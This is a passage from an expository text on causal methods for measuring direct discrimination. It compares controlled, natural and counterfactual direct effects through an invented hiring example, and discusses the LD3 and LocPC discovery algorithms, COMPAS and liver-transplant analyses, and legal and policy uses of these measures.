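The calculations so far rely on knowing that region of birth is a confounder and the credential is a mediator. Analysts of real decisions often don't know this, and experts may disagree about it. Maasch and colleagues favour the controlled direct effect partly because they believe it requires less knowledge of the causal graph than the natural and counterfactual effects do.

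| What the analyst needs to know | Controlled effect | Natural effect | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct causes of the decision | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Which of them are mediators and which are confounders | Needed, unless the analyst fixes all of them | Needed | Needed for x1, not for x0 |
| Confounders of X and M | Not needed | Needed | Needed for x1, not for x0 |
| Whether there is an intermediate confounder | Needed, unless the analyst fixes it too | Needed, and it must count as a mediator | Needed, and it must count as a mediator |

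An analyst doesn't always need to record everything in the first row. A recruiter's mood may affect hiring directly, but it can go unrecorded if it is unrelated to religion and to the other causes of the decision. An analyst can also leave out a direct cause if another recorded variable blocks the same path.

### Why the direct causes are enough

Pearl defines the controlled direct effect of X on the decision Y with all other variables held fixed, then points out that fixing only the other direct causes of Y gives the same result. The equation for Y contains only its direct causes and an error term, so once the direct causes other than X are fixed, nothing earlier in the graph can change Y except by changing X.

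Suppose religion affects who takes a training course, the course helps people obtain the credential, and recruiters see only the credential. The graph then contains the path X → course → M → Y. Fixing the credential blocks this path, so the analyst doesn't need to know that the course exists. Fixing only the course would leave a path through the credential open if religion also affected the credential in other ways.

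The definition of the natural effect can leave out the course too, because the decision depends only on the credential each person would have had. But computing it also requires knowing how often people in the population would hold the credential under x0. When all the error terms are independent, Pearl's formula for this uses the direct causes of the mediators, or another set of variables that removes the confounding between X and M. The analyst therefore needs to know what influences the credential as well as what influences hiring.

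### Sorting the direct causes

In the original hiring example, suppose an analyst knows that region and the credential are the only other direct causes of hiring, but doesn't know which one is the mediator. The analyst can still compare the two religious groups' hiring rates at each combination of region and credential. The difference is −0.10 for credential holders in region Z = 0, −0.30 for credential holders in region Z = 1, and zero for people without the credential in either region. These are controlled effects in Pearl's strict sense because they hold every other direct cause fixed.

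To combine them into a single figure, the analyst usually has to sort the variables. The table shows the formulas' results for each possible sorting.

| | Correct sorting | Region as mediator, credential as confounder | Both as mediators | Both as confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted controlled effect | −0.120 | −0.120 | −0.108 | −0.108 |
| Natural effect | −0.160 | −0.084 | −0.112 | −0.108 |
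| Counterfactual effect for x0 | −0.112 | −0.112 | −0.112 | −0.112 |
| Counterfactual effect for x1 | −0.208 | −0.056 | −0.112 | −0.104 |

The weighted controlled effect changes little, but the natural effect can shrink by almost half. CDE(1) (−0.20) also depends on the sorting, because it fixes the credential and averages over region.

The counterfactual effect for x0 is the same in every column. Its formula weights the differences by P(m | x0, z) P(z | x0), which is the share of x0 members with each combination of credential and region. That share doesn't depend on which variable the analyst calls a mediator. The direct effect for members of x1 with their actual credentials, −0.104, doesn't depend on that choice either.

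If the analyst has recorded every direct cause of the decision, CDE(1) and the weighted controlled effect require sorting, but the counterfactual effect for x0 does not. This is an exception to Maasch and colleagues' claim that the controlled effect requires less structural knowledge than the counterfactual effect.

### Graphical criteria for the natural effect

An analyst who does have a graph can use it to check whether the natural effect can be computed. This involves checking whether sets of variables block paths in the graph. A set blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything it influences.

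Pearl's 2001 criterion requires four sets of variables, W0 to W3, any of which may be empty. The analyst deletes certain arrows from the graph and checks that the sets block every remaining path between two variables.

| Variables to separate | Arrows to delete | Variables to adjust for | What the condition rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and Y | Those out of X and out of M | W0 | Violations of cross-world independence |
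| X and Y | Those out of X and into M | W0, W1 | Confounding of X and Y |
| M and Y | Those out of M | X, W0, W1, W2 | Confounding of M and Y |
| X and M | Those out of X | W0, W3 | Confounding of X and M |

W0, W1 and W3 must not contain anything that X influences, and W2 must not contain anything that M influences. The controlled direct effect requires only the second and third conditions, with W0 empty.

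In the original hiring example, region goes into W1 and the other sets are empty. If members of group x1 tend to live far from an exam centre for historical reasons, distance must go into W3. An analyst with no data on distance can't meet the fourth condition, but can still compute the controlled direct effect.

The criterion also shows why university attendance is a problem when it influences both the credential and hiring. Deleting the arrows for the first condition leaves the path M ← university → Y, which only university attendance can block. W0 can't include attendance because religion influences it, but W2 can, so the sequential formula still gives the controlled effect.

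Pearl's criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because its first condition guarantees cross-world independence for every pair of values of X, while the natural effect requires it only for the pair being compared.

In 2011, Ilya Shpitser and Tyler VanderWeele published a complete criterion for analyses that use a single set of confounders throughout, as in the mediation formula. Maasch and colleagues credit it with settling part of a long debate by showing where the common criteria coincide. Roughly, the set of confounders must remove confounding between X and M, and between the pair (X, M) and Y, without including variables that carry the effect of X. Region meets these conditions in the hiring example, but no set can in the university variation, because attendance both confounds M and Y and carries part of X's effect.

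### Finding the direct causes with LD3

Maasch and colleagues designed an algorithm, local discovery for direct discrimination (LD3), for analysts who have no graph. The analyst supplies X, Y, a list of other variables, a statistical test of independence and a significance level. LD3 then tries to find which variables on the list directly cause Y and whether X does too. As Maasch and colleagues set it out, the algorithm has four stages:

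1. It tests each variable's association with X and Y. It discards variables that are unrelated to both, and those whose association with Y disappears among people with the same X. It sets aside variables that are unrelated to X overall but related to X among people who received the same decision.
2. It takes each remaining variable and compares people who match on X, the variables set aside and all the other remaining variables. If the variable is still associated with Y, LD3 keeps it as a direct cause.
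3. It repeats this check for each variable it set aside, comparing people who match on X, the direct causes from stage 2 and the other variables set aside.
4. It tests whether X and Y are associated among people who match on the direct causes from stage 2. If they are, LD3 reports that X directly causes Y.

Suppose the company's records also include shirt colour, membership of a place of worship and years of experience. LD3 discards shirt colour, which is unrelated to religion and hiring, and membership of a place of worship, which depends on religion but does not itself influence hiring. Experience influences hiring but is unrelated to religion in the applicant pool. Among those hired, however, members of x1 tend to have more experience, because they needed it to overcome the penalty. LD3 sets experience aside in stage 1 and confirms it as a direct cause of hiring in stage 3. With enough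 data, it returns region, the credential and experience, and reports that religion directly causes hiring.

The stage 4 test can detect discrimination that the weighted controlled effect misses. In an earlier example, the company penalised x1 among credential holders and favoured x1 among everyone else. The weighted effect was zero, but religion and hiring would still be associated within each group.

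LD3 does not report which direct causes are confounders and which are mediators. Its number of tests grows linearly with the number of variables, whereas methods that learn a whole graph can need exponentially more.

### What LD3 assumes

LD3's two main assumptions are that Y influences none of the other variables on the list and that the records include every direct cause of Y. The first is reasonable if the analyst uses only information that existed before the decision.

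LD3 also assumes that the causal graph has no cycles, that Y doesn't cause X, and that variables are never independent merely because opposing effects cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation can cause a test to miss a real dependence in a small sample.

The direct causes of Y form a valid adjustment set under the two main assumptions, that Y has no arrows leading out of it and that its direct causes are all recorded. Every path from X to Y then ends with an arrow into Y, and except on the direct path X → Y, that arrow comes from a recorded direct cause. Because the arrow leads out of that cause, the cause is not a collider on the path, so adjusting for it blocks the path. This holds for paths through confounders or mediators, and for paths that confound M and Y. Any remaining association between X and Y therefore comes from the direct arrow.

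Hidden variables don't bias the estimate of the direct effect if they don't directly cause the outcome. Maasch and colleagues simulated a system with a true direct effect of 1.25 and hid one variable at a time. The average estimate stayed at 1.25 when they hid any of three variables that did not directly cause the outcome. When they hid a confounder that directly caused the outcome, the estimate was sometimes nearly right (1.22 and 1.26) and sometimes far off (1.70 and 1.72). Hiding a mediator made no difference because LD3 used an earlier variable on the same path instead.

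In the earlier variation where the company ignores religion but unrecorded motivation affects both the credential and hiring, LD3 would wrongly indicate that religion directly causes hiring. More data would make this result look more convincing, because the association does exist in the records even though it doesn't reflect a direct effect.

A small sample can cause LD3 to miss direct causes that the analyst recorded. On a simulated benchmark about grape production in Tuscany, it found 55% of the outcome's direct causes from 250 observations, 74% from 500 and 95% from 1,000. Every variable it selected was a direct cause. But an analyst who adjusts for only half of the direct causes may still mistake confounding or an indirect effect for discrimination.

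### Why not adjust for everything?

Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that, under their two main assumptions, an analyst could skip LD3 and adjust for every variable on the list without causing bias. Adjusting for the extra variables may open new paths between X and Y, but adjusting for the direct causes also blocks those paths, just before they reach Y.

One reason given for not adjusting for all the variables is that irrelevant ones make estimates less precise. In a simulation with linear equations, adjusting for all the variables made the variance of the estimate about 8 to 10 times as large as adjusting for the direct causes. However, neither variance fell as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000, which is unusual for a regression estimate, so this ratio may be a poor guide to other data.

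In a second simulation, with nonlinear equations, adjusting for the direct causes gave an average estimate of about 0.35. Adjusting for everything gave averages from −0.01 to 0.24, depending on the sample size. In theory, neither approach should have been biased, so an unbiased formula is not enough if the estimation method handles many variables poorly.

Their other reason is that a short list of direct causes can suggest what to reform. LD3 reduced the list to about 2 of 44 variables in one benchmark system and about 5 of 221 in another. If education were on such a list, for example, a regulator could ask whether the decision-maker should use it.

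These are good reasons to look for the direct causes, but they concern precision and usefulness. If every direct cause is in the records and the decision comes last, the analyst can compute a controlled effect with all other variables fixed, without knowing anything else about the graph. Almost all the difficulty is in having the right records, and LD3 can't check whether the analyst has them.

### Recidivism scores and liver transplants

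Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, had scored each defendant from 1 to 10. They compared LD3 with PC, a standard algorithm that learns the whole graph, and LDECC, which learns the part around a chosen variable. They ran all three at several significance levels and estimated the weighted controlled effects with double machine learning, which uses flexible prediction models to adjust for other variables.

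LD3 always identified age, previous offences, the degree of the charge and juvenile felonies as direct causes of the score. At the loosest significance level, it also identified sex and juvenile misdemeanours. The developer of COMPAS says that the program uses juvenile delinquency, which neither PC nor LDECC identified as a direct cause at any significance level. Black defendants' scores were 1.63 points higher on average, and the estimated direct effect of race was about 0.7 points.

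The second study examined sex and liver transplants in the United States, using data on 21,101 adult patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. In both periods, LD3 identified age, region, weight, diagnosis, education, ethnicity, initial liver disease severity score and whether a patient had an active exception to the usual scoring as direct causes of receiving a liver. In the later period, it also identified payment method. The unadjusted difference between men and women was 4.9 percentage points in 2017–2019. After adjustment, the difference was about 3 points in each period.

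| Range of results across settings | LD3 | PC | LDECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and COMPAS score (points out of 10) | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 to 1.56 |
| Race and reoffending within two years (percentage points) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 5.9 | 0.6 to 8.2 |
| Sex and receiving a liver (percentage points) | 2.5 to 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.9 | 3.2 to 4.9 |
| Independence tests, liver data | 71 to 75 | 35,943 to 72,517 | 3,188 to 69,926 |
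| Running time, liver data (seconds) | About 0.1 | 232 to 528 | 20 to 520 |

On the COMPAS data, PC and LDECC took on average 46 times as long as LD3. They also made obvious mistakes on the liver data. PC's output showed a patient's weight and height influencing their sex, and LDECC's showed receiving a liver influencing facts recorded before the transplant.

LD3's estimates were more stable, but they were sometimes inconsistent with the results of its test for a direct cause. For actual reoffending, its estimates of the direct effect of race were all close to zero, yet the test identified race as a direct cause at two of the three significance levels. Race could have opposite effects in different groups of defendants that average to nearly zero, or the test could have given a false positive.

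The figures are also better understood as averages over the combinations of characteristics that people in the data actually have, like the −0.108 in the hiring example. They aren't quite the weighted controlled effect that Maasch and colleagues define, because that definition multiplies P(z) by P(m), which requires sorting the direct causes, and LD3 doesn't do that.

The second assumption is doubtful in both studies. The developer says that COMPAS considers factors beyond criminal history and juvenile delinquency, but the analysis has only seven variables besides race and the score. If an omitted factor differs between Black and white defendants, its influence may appear as a direct effect of race. Maasch and colleagues accept that the public data can't rule this out and describe their results as preliminary. All three algorithms found that race directly affects the score, but this is weak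 evidence because they would all make the same error if an important factor were missing.

For the liver study, Maasch and colleagues say they included every possible direct cause available in the dataset. But all the variables except the outcome date from when a patient registered or joined the waiting list. Patients' health can change while they wait, and allocation depends on medical urgency. If health changes differently for men and women, the analysis may count the consequences of that difference as a direct effect of sex.

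### Learning only the part around the decision

An analyst may be able to tell from data that two variables are directly linked, but not which causes the other. LD3 avoids this problem because the analyst already knows that the decision comes last. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-Style Local Causal Discovery* (Loranchet and Assaad, 2025) addresses the more general case, without that knowledge.

Different graphs can imply the same independences, so no independence test can distinguish them. An essential graph summarises a group of such graphs, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph and a plain line where it varies. The controlled effect of X on Y can be computed from an essential graph if and only if no plain line touches Y. If one does, the analyst can't tell whether the variable at its other end is a cause of Y to adjust for or an effect to leave alone.

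Loranchet and Assaad's LocPC algorithm starts by linking Y to every other variable. It removes a link if the pair is independent given some set of the other variables still linked to Y, trying progressively larger sets. It then repeats this for each variable still linked to Y, then for their neighbours, up to a chosen number of steps from Y. It draws its first arrows by finding colliders. If A and C are each linked to B but not to each other, and B was not in the set that made A and C independent, the arrows must be A → B ← C. It infers further arrows by ruling out directions that would create a cycle or a collider that the tests would have revealed.

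A second version, LocPC-CDE, moves outwards one step at a time and stops once every link to Y has a direction. It also stops if X has no direct link to Y, which means the controlled direct effect is zero, or if learning more of the graph provably cannot settle the remaining directions.

Loranchet and Assaad evaluated the algorithm on simulated systems of 10 to 200 variables, with 5,000 observations each. It usually needed fewer tests than the other methods, especially in large systems. It nearly always detected when the controlled effect could be computed, but every method they tried detected less than half of the cases where it could not, so analysts should be cautious when such an algorithm reports that an effect is computable.

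Loranchet and Assaad also used data on the incidence of diseases in 101 French departments to look for causes of diabetes. PC and LocPC-CDE both identified chronic kidney disease and vascular disease as causes, but LocPC-CDE needed 170 tests, compared with 1,613 for PC. Diabetes is itself a well-known cause of both conditions, so the arrows may point the wrong way. Loranchet and Assaad say that these data can't establish causes.

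LocPC is less useful in most fairness analyses. If the decision Y comes last, every variable directly linked to it must be one of its causes, so no edge directions around Y need to be determined. LocPC also assumes that no two variables have a hidden common cause, which is stricter than LD3's requirement. The hiring example violates LocPC's assumption because unrecorded history links religion to region of birth.

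Loranchet and Assaad warn that the confidence interval can be misleading if an analyst uses the same data to choose the variables and to estimate the effect. This warning also applies to LD3. They suggest using a separate part of the data for each task.

### Sorting variables without a full graph

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is another way to handle an incompletely known causal graph. The analyst only has to sort the variables into confounders and mediators, which is enough to compute all three direct effects under the model's assumption about hidden variables.

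Sorting the variables requires far less knowledge than drawing a complete graph. If the company holds 30 facts about each applicant, the analyst must answer 30 yes-or-no questions, whereas a complete graph would require a judgement about each of the 435 pairs of facts. Including a variable that doesn't influence the decision reduces precision but doesn't cause bias, as is also the case under LD3's assumptions.

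The model treats an intermediate confounder as a mediator, and LD3 leads to the same choice because it adjusts for every direct cause. In the university variation, an analyst who uses LD3's output would estimate the effect of religion among equally educated credential holders as −0.05. To obtain the estimate of −0.15, which allows university attendance to vary, the analyst would have to know that religion influences attendance. The controlled effect can therefore allow for an intermediate confounder only if the analyst has some structural knowledge too.

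Sorting variables into confounders and mediators can still be difficult, as in the earlier examples of location. A mistake can change the result a great deal, as with the natural effect, which ranged from −0.084 to −0.160. LD3 can't help, because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

The controlled effect has two advantages over the natural effect. An analyst who fixes every other direct cause doesn't need to sort the variables, and unrecorded confounders of X and M don't bias the result. But the counterfactual effect for x0 and the direct effect for members of x1 with their actual credentials share both advantages. Each is also a single figure for an identifiable group of people, unlike a list of controlled effects at different combinations of characteristics. Needing less structural knowledge is therefore a good reason to prefer the controlled effect to the natural effect and the counterfactual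 effect for x1, but a weak reason to prefer it to the direct effects that leave people's actual credentials unchanged.

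## Arguments for and against choosing the controlled direct effect

Maasch and colleagues advise analysts who suspect direct discrimination to estimate the controlled direct effect. Their argument has three premises:

1. The analyst wants to know whether the protected attribute is a direct cause of the decision.
2. The controlled, natural and counterfactual direct effects are all non-zero if and only if it is.
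3. The controlled effect requires the fewest untestable assumptions and the least knowledge of the causal graph.

Only one direction of the "if and only if" holds, so the three effects are not equally good tests for direct discrimination. Courts and policymakers also often want to know more than whether a direct cause exists. Both are reasons not to choose an effect just because it is the easiest to use.

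### What a zero effect can hide

A non-zero direct effect shows direct influence. If religion had no direct influence on hiring, each applicant would receive the same decision in either group at any fixed credential status, so all three effects would be averages of zeros and therefore zero. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this. Maasch and colleagues also cite Zhang and Bareinboim for the converse, that direct influence always makes the controlled effect non-zero, but the proofs don't show that. Zhang and Bareinboim list all three effects as able to detect direct discrimination, which means only that each is non-zero in some model where direct discrimination exists.

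A slightly altered version of one model from their proofs shows how the converse fails. A hidden trait is present in 10% of people. Members of x1 succeed only if they lack the trait, and members of x0 succeed only if they have it. Changing everyone from x0 to x1 raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, so the controlled and natural effects are both 0.8. But if half of people had the trait, the success rate would be 50% either way, and every direct effect would be zero even though changing X would reverse the outcome for every person.

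Effects can also cancel across values of the mediator. In a version of the hiring example without regions, suppose the company favours x1 by 20 percentage points among applicants without the credential and penalises x1 by 20 points among those with it, so CDE(0) is +0.20 and CDE(1) is −0.20. The averages depend on how many people in each group hold the credential.

| Hold the credential (x0, x1) | Weighted controlled effect | Natural effect, credentials under x0 | Natural effect, credentials under x1 |
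|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 50%, 10% | +0.08 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no regions, the counterfactual direct effect in either group equals the natural effect with credentials under x0. An analyst who relied on the weighted effect would miss the discrimination in the top row, and one who relied on the usual natural effect would miss it in the middle row. In the bottom row every average is zero, even though the company would, on average, treat each person differently depending on their group. CDE(0) and CDE(1) show the unequal treatment in all three rows.

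Even when all three effects are non-zero, they can have opposite signs, which changes which group appears to benefit. In the simulation where Zhang and Bareinboim found a large direct effect behind a tiny raw gap, the controlled effect was +0.66, while the natural effect was −0.80 and the counterfactual effect −0.81. A controlled effect of +0.66 means that the attribute helps at least 66% of people when the other variables are set to the chosen values. A natural effect of −0.80 means that it harms at least 80% of people when the mediator has the value it would naturally have. At least 46% of people must therefore be helped in the first case and harmed in the second. Each figure correctly indicates a direct influence, but any one of them alone would give a misleading idea of whom it favours.

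Cancellation also matters when developers use the controlled direct effect to train a fair model. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, call a model fair if it does not learn the controlled direct effect of the protected attribute, and they add a training penalty to discourage the model from learning it. Because estimating the effect for every combination of characteristics would be slow, they group people by propensity score, the probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to one of the attribute's two groups. They assume that the effect is about the same for everyone with the same score.

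One of their tests used 71,809 credit records, with age as the protected attribute. For a model built from decision trees, a strong penalty reduced the gap in approval rates between people over 50 and younger people from 28 to 9 percentage points, while the share of approvals that were correct fell from 96% to 89%. But this test penalised a single average difference between the age groups, so a model that favoured older customers at some propensity scores and younger customers at others could have avoided the penalty.

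### Looking at narrower groups

Plečko and Bareinboim rank measures of discrimination by how much they can detect. They call a measure of direct discrimination admissible if it is always zero when there is no direct arrow from X to Y. One admissible measure is more powerful than another if, whenever it is zero, the other is zero too.

By this standard, measures become more powerful as they cover narrower sets of people. The natural direct effect is the least powerful. The counterfactual effects for the two groups, taken together, are more powerful. The effects at each value of the covariates are more powerful still, as in the earlier start-up example, where discrimination showed up fully only within age groups. The effect on a single person is the most powerful, but nobody can observe it.

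The same reasoning applies to controlled effects. Under the standard fairness model, the weighted, natural and counterfactual effects are all weighted averages of these differences:

CDE(m, z) = E[Y | x1, m, z] − E[Y | x0, m, z]

If CDE(m, z) is zero for every combination of mediator and confounder values, all the averages must be zero. But an average can be zero even when some controlled effects are not, so checking every controlled effect can detect direct effects that an average misses.

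Analysts who want to detect direct discrimination therefore have a good reason to choose controlled effects, but not the weighted one. The final test in LD3, Maasch and colleagues' algorithm, is a better fit because opposite effects at different combinations do not cancel in it. Neither this test nor the full list of controlled effects can detect opposite effects on people with identical records, as in the model with the hidden trait.

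Narrower comparisons also include fewer people. If the invented company had 1,000 applicants, the estimated penalty for credentialed x1 applicants from region Z = 0 would have a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points, so an analyst would probably fail to detect the true penalty of 10 points. The 30-point penalty in the other region would be easy to detect, with a margin of about ±13. An analyst who tested 100 combinations separately at the usual 5% level would also expect about five false alarms if there were no discrimination. A single test of all the combinations avoids this problem but does not identify which applicants the company treats differently.

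### Fewer assumptions for what purpose?

Maasch and colleagues are right that measuring the controlled direct effect requires fewer assumptions than measuring the natural direct effect. But the extra assumptions matter much less if the analyst only wants to know whether a direct influence exists.

The mediation formula for the natural effect averages the differences CDE(m, z). Suppose the records contain everything that confounds X and Y or M and Y, as the controlled effect also requires. If religion has no direct influence, every difference is zero, so the formula gives zero whether or not cross-world independence holds. An unrecorded confounder of religion and the credential would change the weights in the average but not this result. The same is true of the formula for the counterfactual effect. A non-zero result from either formula, with enough data, therefore shows that religion has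 a direct influence on hiring, even if it does not equal the true natural or counterfactual effect.

In the version of the hiring example with sociable applicants, for instance, the formula gives the wrong size for the natural effect, but the conclusion that the company discriminates is correct.

When used to test for direct influence, all three formulas depend on the same doubtful assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both the credential and the decision. The controlled effect has an advantage only when the analyst wants to know how large an effect is, because the three effects measure different things and are then no longer interchangeable. Its advantage of requiring less knowledge of the causal structure is also limited, since the direct effects that keep people's actual credentials share most of it.

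### What courts ask

Pearl translates the appeals-court ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996) into the natural direct effect, where the employee's race, sex or religion changes and "everything else" stays the same. Di Stefano and colleagues cite the same ruling for their definition of fairness, which uses the controlled direct effect. Zhang and Bareinboim also describe the controlled effect as the one that meets the "ceteris paribus" ("other things being equal") condition.

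For a single applicant, the controlled and natural direct effects can agree. Suppose a member of x1 who holds the credential sues the company. The court compares the decisions this person would receive as a member of x1 and as a member of x0, with the credential in both cases. This comparison gives the individual controlled effect at m = 1. It also gives the individual natural effect with the mediator at its value under x1, because the applicant obtained the credential as a member of x1.

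The readings differ once an analyst averages over many people. CDE(1) describes a pool in which everyone holds the credential, including applicants who never obtained it. Pearl's version describes a pool in which everyone has the credentials they would have had as members of x0. Neither describes the members of x1 who applied. If they sued as a group, the most relevant figure would be −0.104, the direct effect for members of x1 with their actual credentials.

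An average effect cannot establish that a particular applicant lost a job because of religion, but a controlled effect can set a minimum probability that this happened. For a rejected x1 applicant with the credential from region Z = 1, the minimum is the 30-point penalty divided by the 70% rejection rate, or 43%, and the maximum is 86%. Civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not. Because 50% falls inside this range, the applicant would need other evidence, such as testimony about how the recruiter reached the decision.

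The phrase "everything else" also leaves open which characteristics to hold fixed. Di Stefano and colleagues propose holding a characteristic fixed only if it does not precede the protected attribute, does not directly measure something discriminatory, and is relevant to the decision. For an office job, they would not hold physical strength fixed, because it is irrelevant to the work. If the employer favours strong applicants and men are stronger on average, that advantage is then part of the direct effect of sex. Holding strength fixed would exclude it. The controlled effect therefore depends on a judgement about what an employer may legitimately consider, as it did with university attendance.

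The court's test in *Carson* concerns disparate treatment, the US legal term for when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. Under a second doctrine, disparate impact, a practice that does not mention the attribute can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing to explain that a plaintiff must also show a causal connection between the practice and the disparity.

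If members of x1 challenged the credential requirement on these grounds, the court would want to know how much of the hiring gap the requirement causes. The controlled direct effect cannot measure this because it holds the credential fixed. The premise that analysts want to know whether the attribute directly causes the decision is therefore reasonable for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact.

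### The policy case

Maasch and colleagues also point out that policy researchers have often preferred the controlled effect. One of their sources is a short 2013 article by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, *Policy-Relevant Proportions for Direct Effects*. Researchers who follow this approach report the proportion eliminated, the share of the total effect that would disappear if a policy gave everyone the same mediator value:

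PE(m) = (total effect − CDE(m)) / total effect

*Using graphic modelling to identify modifiable mediators* shows how the controlled direct effect can guide policy. It estimates how much of the effect of being born in a deprived area on later unemployment would disappear if one mediator were changed at a time. With no absences from school, the controlled direct effect would be 0.043, and 38% of the total effect would disappear. If no mothers smoked during pregnancy, the controlled direct effect would be 0.058, and 19% would disappear. Preventing congenital anomalies would remove only 1%. If the estimates are right, a government that wants to weaken the link between deprivation and unemployment has more to gain from improving school attendance than from changing either of the other two mediators.

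A natural indirect effect does not provide this information. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns that even if half of an effect passes through a mediator, blocking the mediator may not prevent half of the cases. In the hiring example, the usual split makes one-third of the total effect indirect. But if everyone held the credential, the total effect would shrink only from −0.24 to −0.20, a reduction of 17%. If nobody held it, the effect would disappear, because the company discriminates only among credential holders.

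These percentages don't measure whether a policy is desirable. Abolishing the credential would eliminate the whole effect, but the company would then hire only 20% of each group, a smaller share than it hires from either group now. The percentages also describe the effect of religion rather than the raw gap. If everyone held the credential, the raw gap would be −0.26, almost the same as the current −0.264, because most members of x1 would still come from the region where the company penalises them most. Both forecasts assume that the company would keep treating applicants with a given credential status as it does now.

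According to the same critique, natural direct effects have no clear use in public health policy. Its example is hormone therapy and breast cancer, with mammography as the mediator. The controlled effect is the therapy's effect if doctors persuaded every woman to have a mammogram, while the natural effect is its effect if each woman had the screening she would have had without the therapy. No health service could arrange the latter for women on the therapy, because nobody knows what each of them would otherwise have done. Naimi (2014) also lists ambiguous policy implications as a problem with natural effects, along with the cross-world assumptions and the difficulty of identifying these effects by experiment.

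Pearl replies that some policies change how a cause operates without setting the mediator. The headache-free drug was one example, and a law that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex is another. If employers could not learn the applicant's sex in any other way, any remaining difference between men and women in hiring would come from the indirect effect, and a policymaker could try to predict that difference from data collected before the law. Similarly, a company that is considering keeping a decision secret from a competitor might want to estimate the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction.

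Pearl's reply is particularly strong in discrimination cases, because the usual remedy is to stop an employer from considering the attribute. That remedy leaves everyone with the credentials they already have, so the direct effects computed with people's actual credentials predict how much the raw gap would shrink. CDE(1) would be the right figure for a reform that gave everyone the credential or required it of all applicants.

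*The primary importance of the research question* (2020) takes the same view in medicine. Its example is a new intervention meant to reduce lung damage from smoking by preventing people from inhaling the harmful chemicals. Controlled and natural effects answer different questions about this intervention, so researchers should decide what they want to know before comparing the assumptions each effect requires. By this standard, the argument for the controlled effect rightly starts with the research question, but it assumes that every fairness analyst has the same one.

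### Dividing the total effect

One objection to the controlled direct effect is that it does not divide a disparity into direct and indirect shares. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a main reason why fairness researchers use natural effects. They reply that the shares are unnecessary if the analyst only needs an indication of whether there is direct discrimination. That is true, but a court deciding how much of a disparity an employer must justify does need the shares.

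A better reply is that the controlled effect can be one part of an exact division. *Targeting continuity of care and polypharmacy to reduce drug–drug interaction* uses a method that divides the total effect into four parts. Apart from the controlled effect, they are:

- the **reference interaction**, the change in the direct effect when people have the credentials they would have had under x0 instead of all having the value m;
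- the **mediated interaction**, which arises when religion changes both who holds the credential and how much the company values it;
- the **pure indirect effect**, the result of changing people's credentials from those under x0 to those under x1 while the company treats everyone as a member of x0.

| Part of the total effect | Nobody holds the credential (m = 0) | Everyone holds the credential (m = 1) |
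|---|---|---|
| Controlled effect, CDE(m) | 0 | −0.20 |
| Reference interaction | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| Mediated interaction | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Pure indirect effect | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Total effect | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Proportion eliminated | 100% | 17% |

In both columns, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction add up to the natural direct effect of −0.16. The choice of m therefore changes the two components but not their sum.

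This division still has the difficulties of natural effects, however. Estimating the last three parts separately normally requires cross-world independence. Without it, an analyst can still estimate their sum, which is the total effect minus the controlled effect. But estimating the total effect requires data on anything that confounds religion and the credential, such as the distance to an exam centre. An analyst without such data could calculate CDE(1) correctly and still get the proportion eliminated wrong.

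Proportions eliminated are also not shares of a whole, because the same part of the effect can disappear under more than one policy. In the unemployment study, the researchers calculated the proportion separately for each of eight mediators, and the results add up to 108%. For a ninth mediator, exclusion from school, the controlled direct effect was larger than the total effect. The researchers suggested that the direct and indirect effects might have opposite signs, and they did not report a proportion.

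The alternatives to the controlled direct effect also have a weakness, which is that their values can depend on where the interaction is counted. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that definitions whose direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect generally do so by including the interaction in one or more of those effects. In the hiring example, the natural direct effect is −0.16 or −0.08 depending on this choice. The controlled direct effect does not give the direct share of the disparity, but an analyst who uses the natural direct effect instead has to choose between these two values.

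### Choosing the mediator value and the weights

Another objection is that the controlled effect depends on m. With one yes-or-no mediator, the analyst can report the effect at both values. With ten such mediators, there are 1,024 controlled effects, and an analyst who reports only a few could choose the ones that suit a client. How researchers define the mediator can matter too. The drug-interaction study examined whether patients with more continuity of care were less likely to receive harmful drug combinations. Continuity gave no direct protection when the mediator was fixed so that nobody took many drugs at once, but the researchers reported that continuity could still help when the mediator was fixed so that nobody took an excessive number.

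But these differences are real. A company that penalises x1 only among credential holders treats people differently according to their credentials, and a single number would hide that. When no policy under consideration determines m, the analyst can guard against selective reporting by choosing which values of m to report before looking at the results.

Some values of m are also impossible to impose on everyone, such as 20 years' work experience for applicants who are 25. This is a serious problem if the controlled effect is meant to predict a policy's result. It matters less if the aim is to detect discrimination, because an experimenter can put a credential on a fake application even if no government could give it to every applicant. The value still has to be believable, because an application from a 25-year-old with 20 years' experience would only show how recruiters react to an obvious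 mistake.

Even a possible value of the mediator may be irrelevant to the people who apply. Suppose a company would penalise x1 applicants with doctorates, but nobody with a doctorate has applied. The controlled direct effect for doctorate holders is negative, but the company has harmed no one in this way, so the figure is of no use to someone seeking compensation. A regulator might want to know it, because people with doctorates could apply next year. The regulator would need an experiment, since the company's records contain no decisions about applicants with doctorates.

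Analysts can avoid listing a controlled direct effect for every mediator value by calculating the weighted controlled effect, but then they have to choose the weights. Maasch and colleagues use P(m), the mediator's distribution in the whole population.

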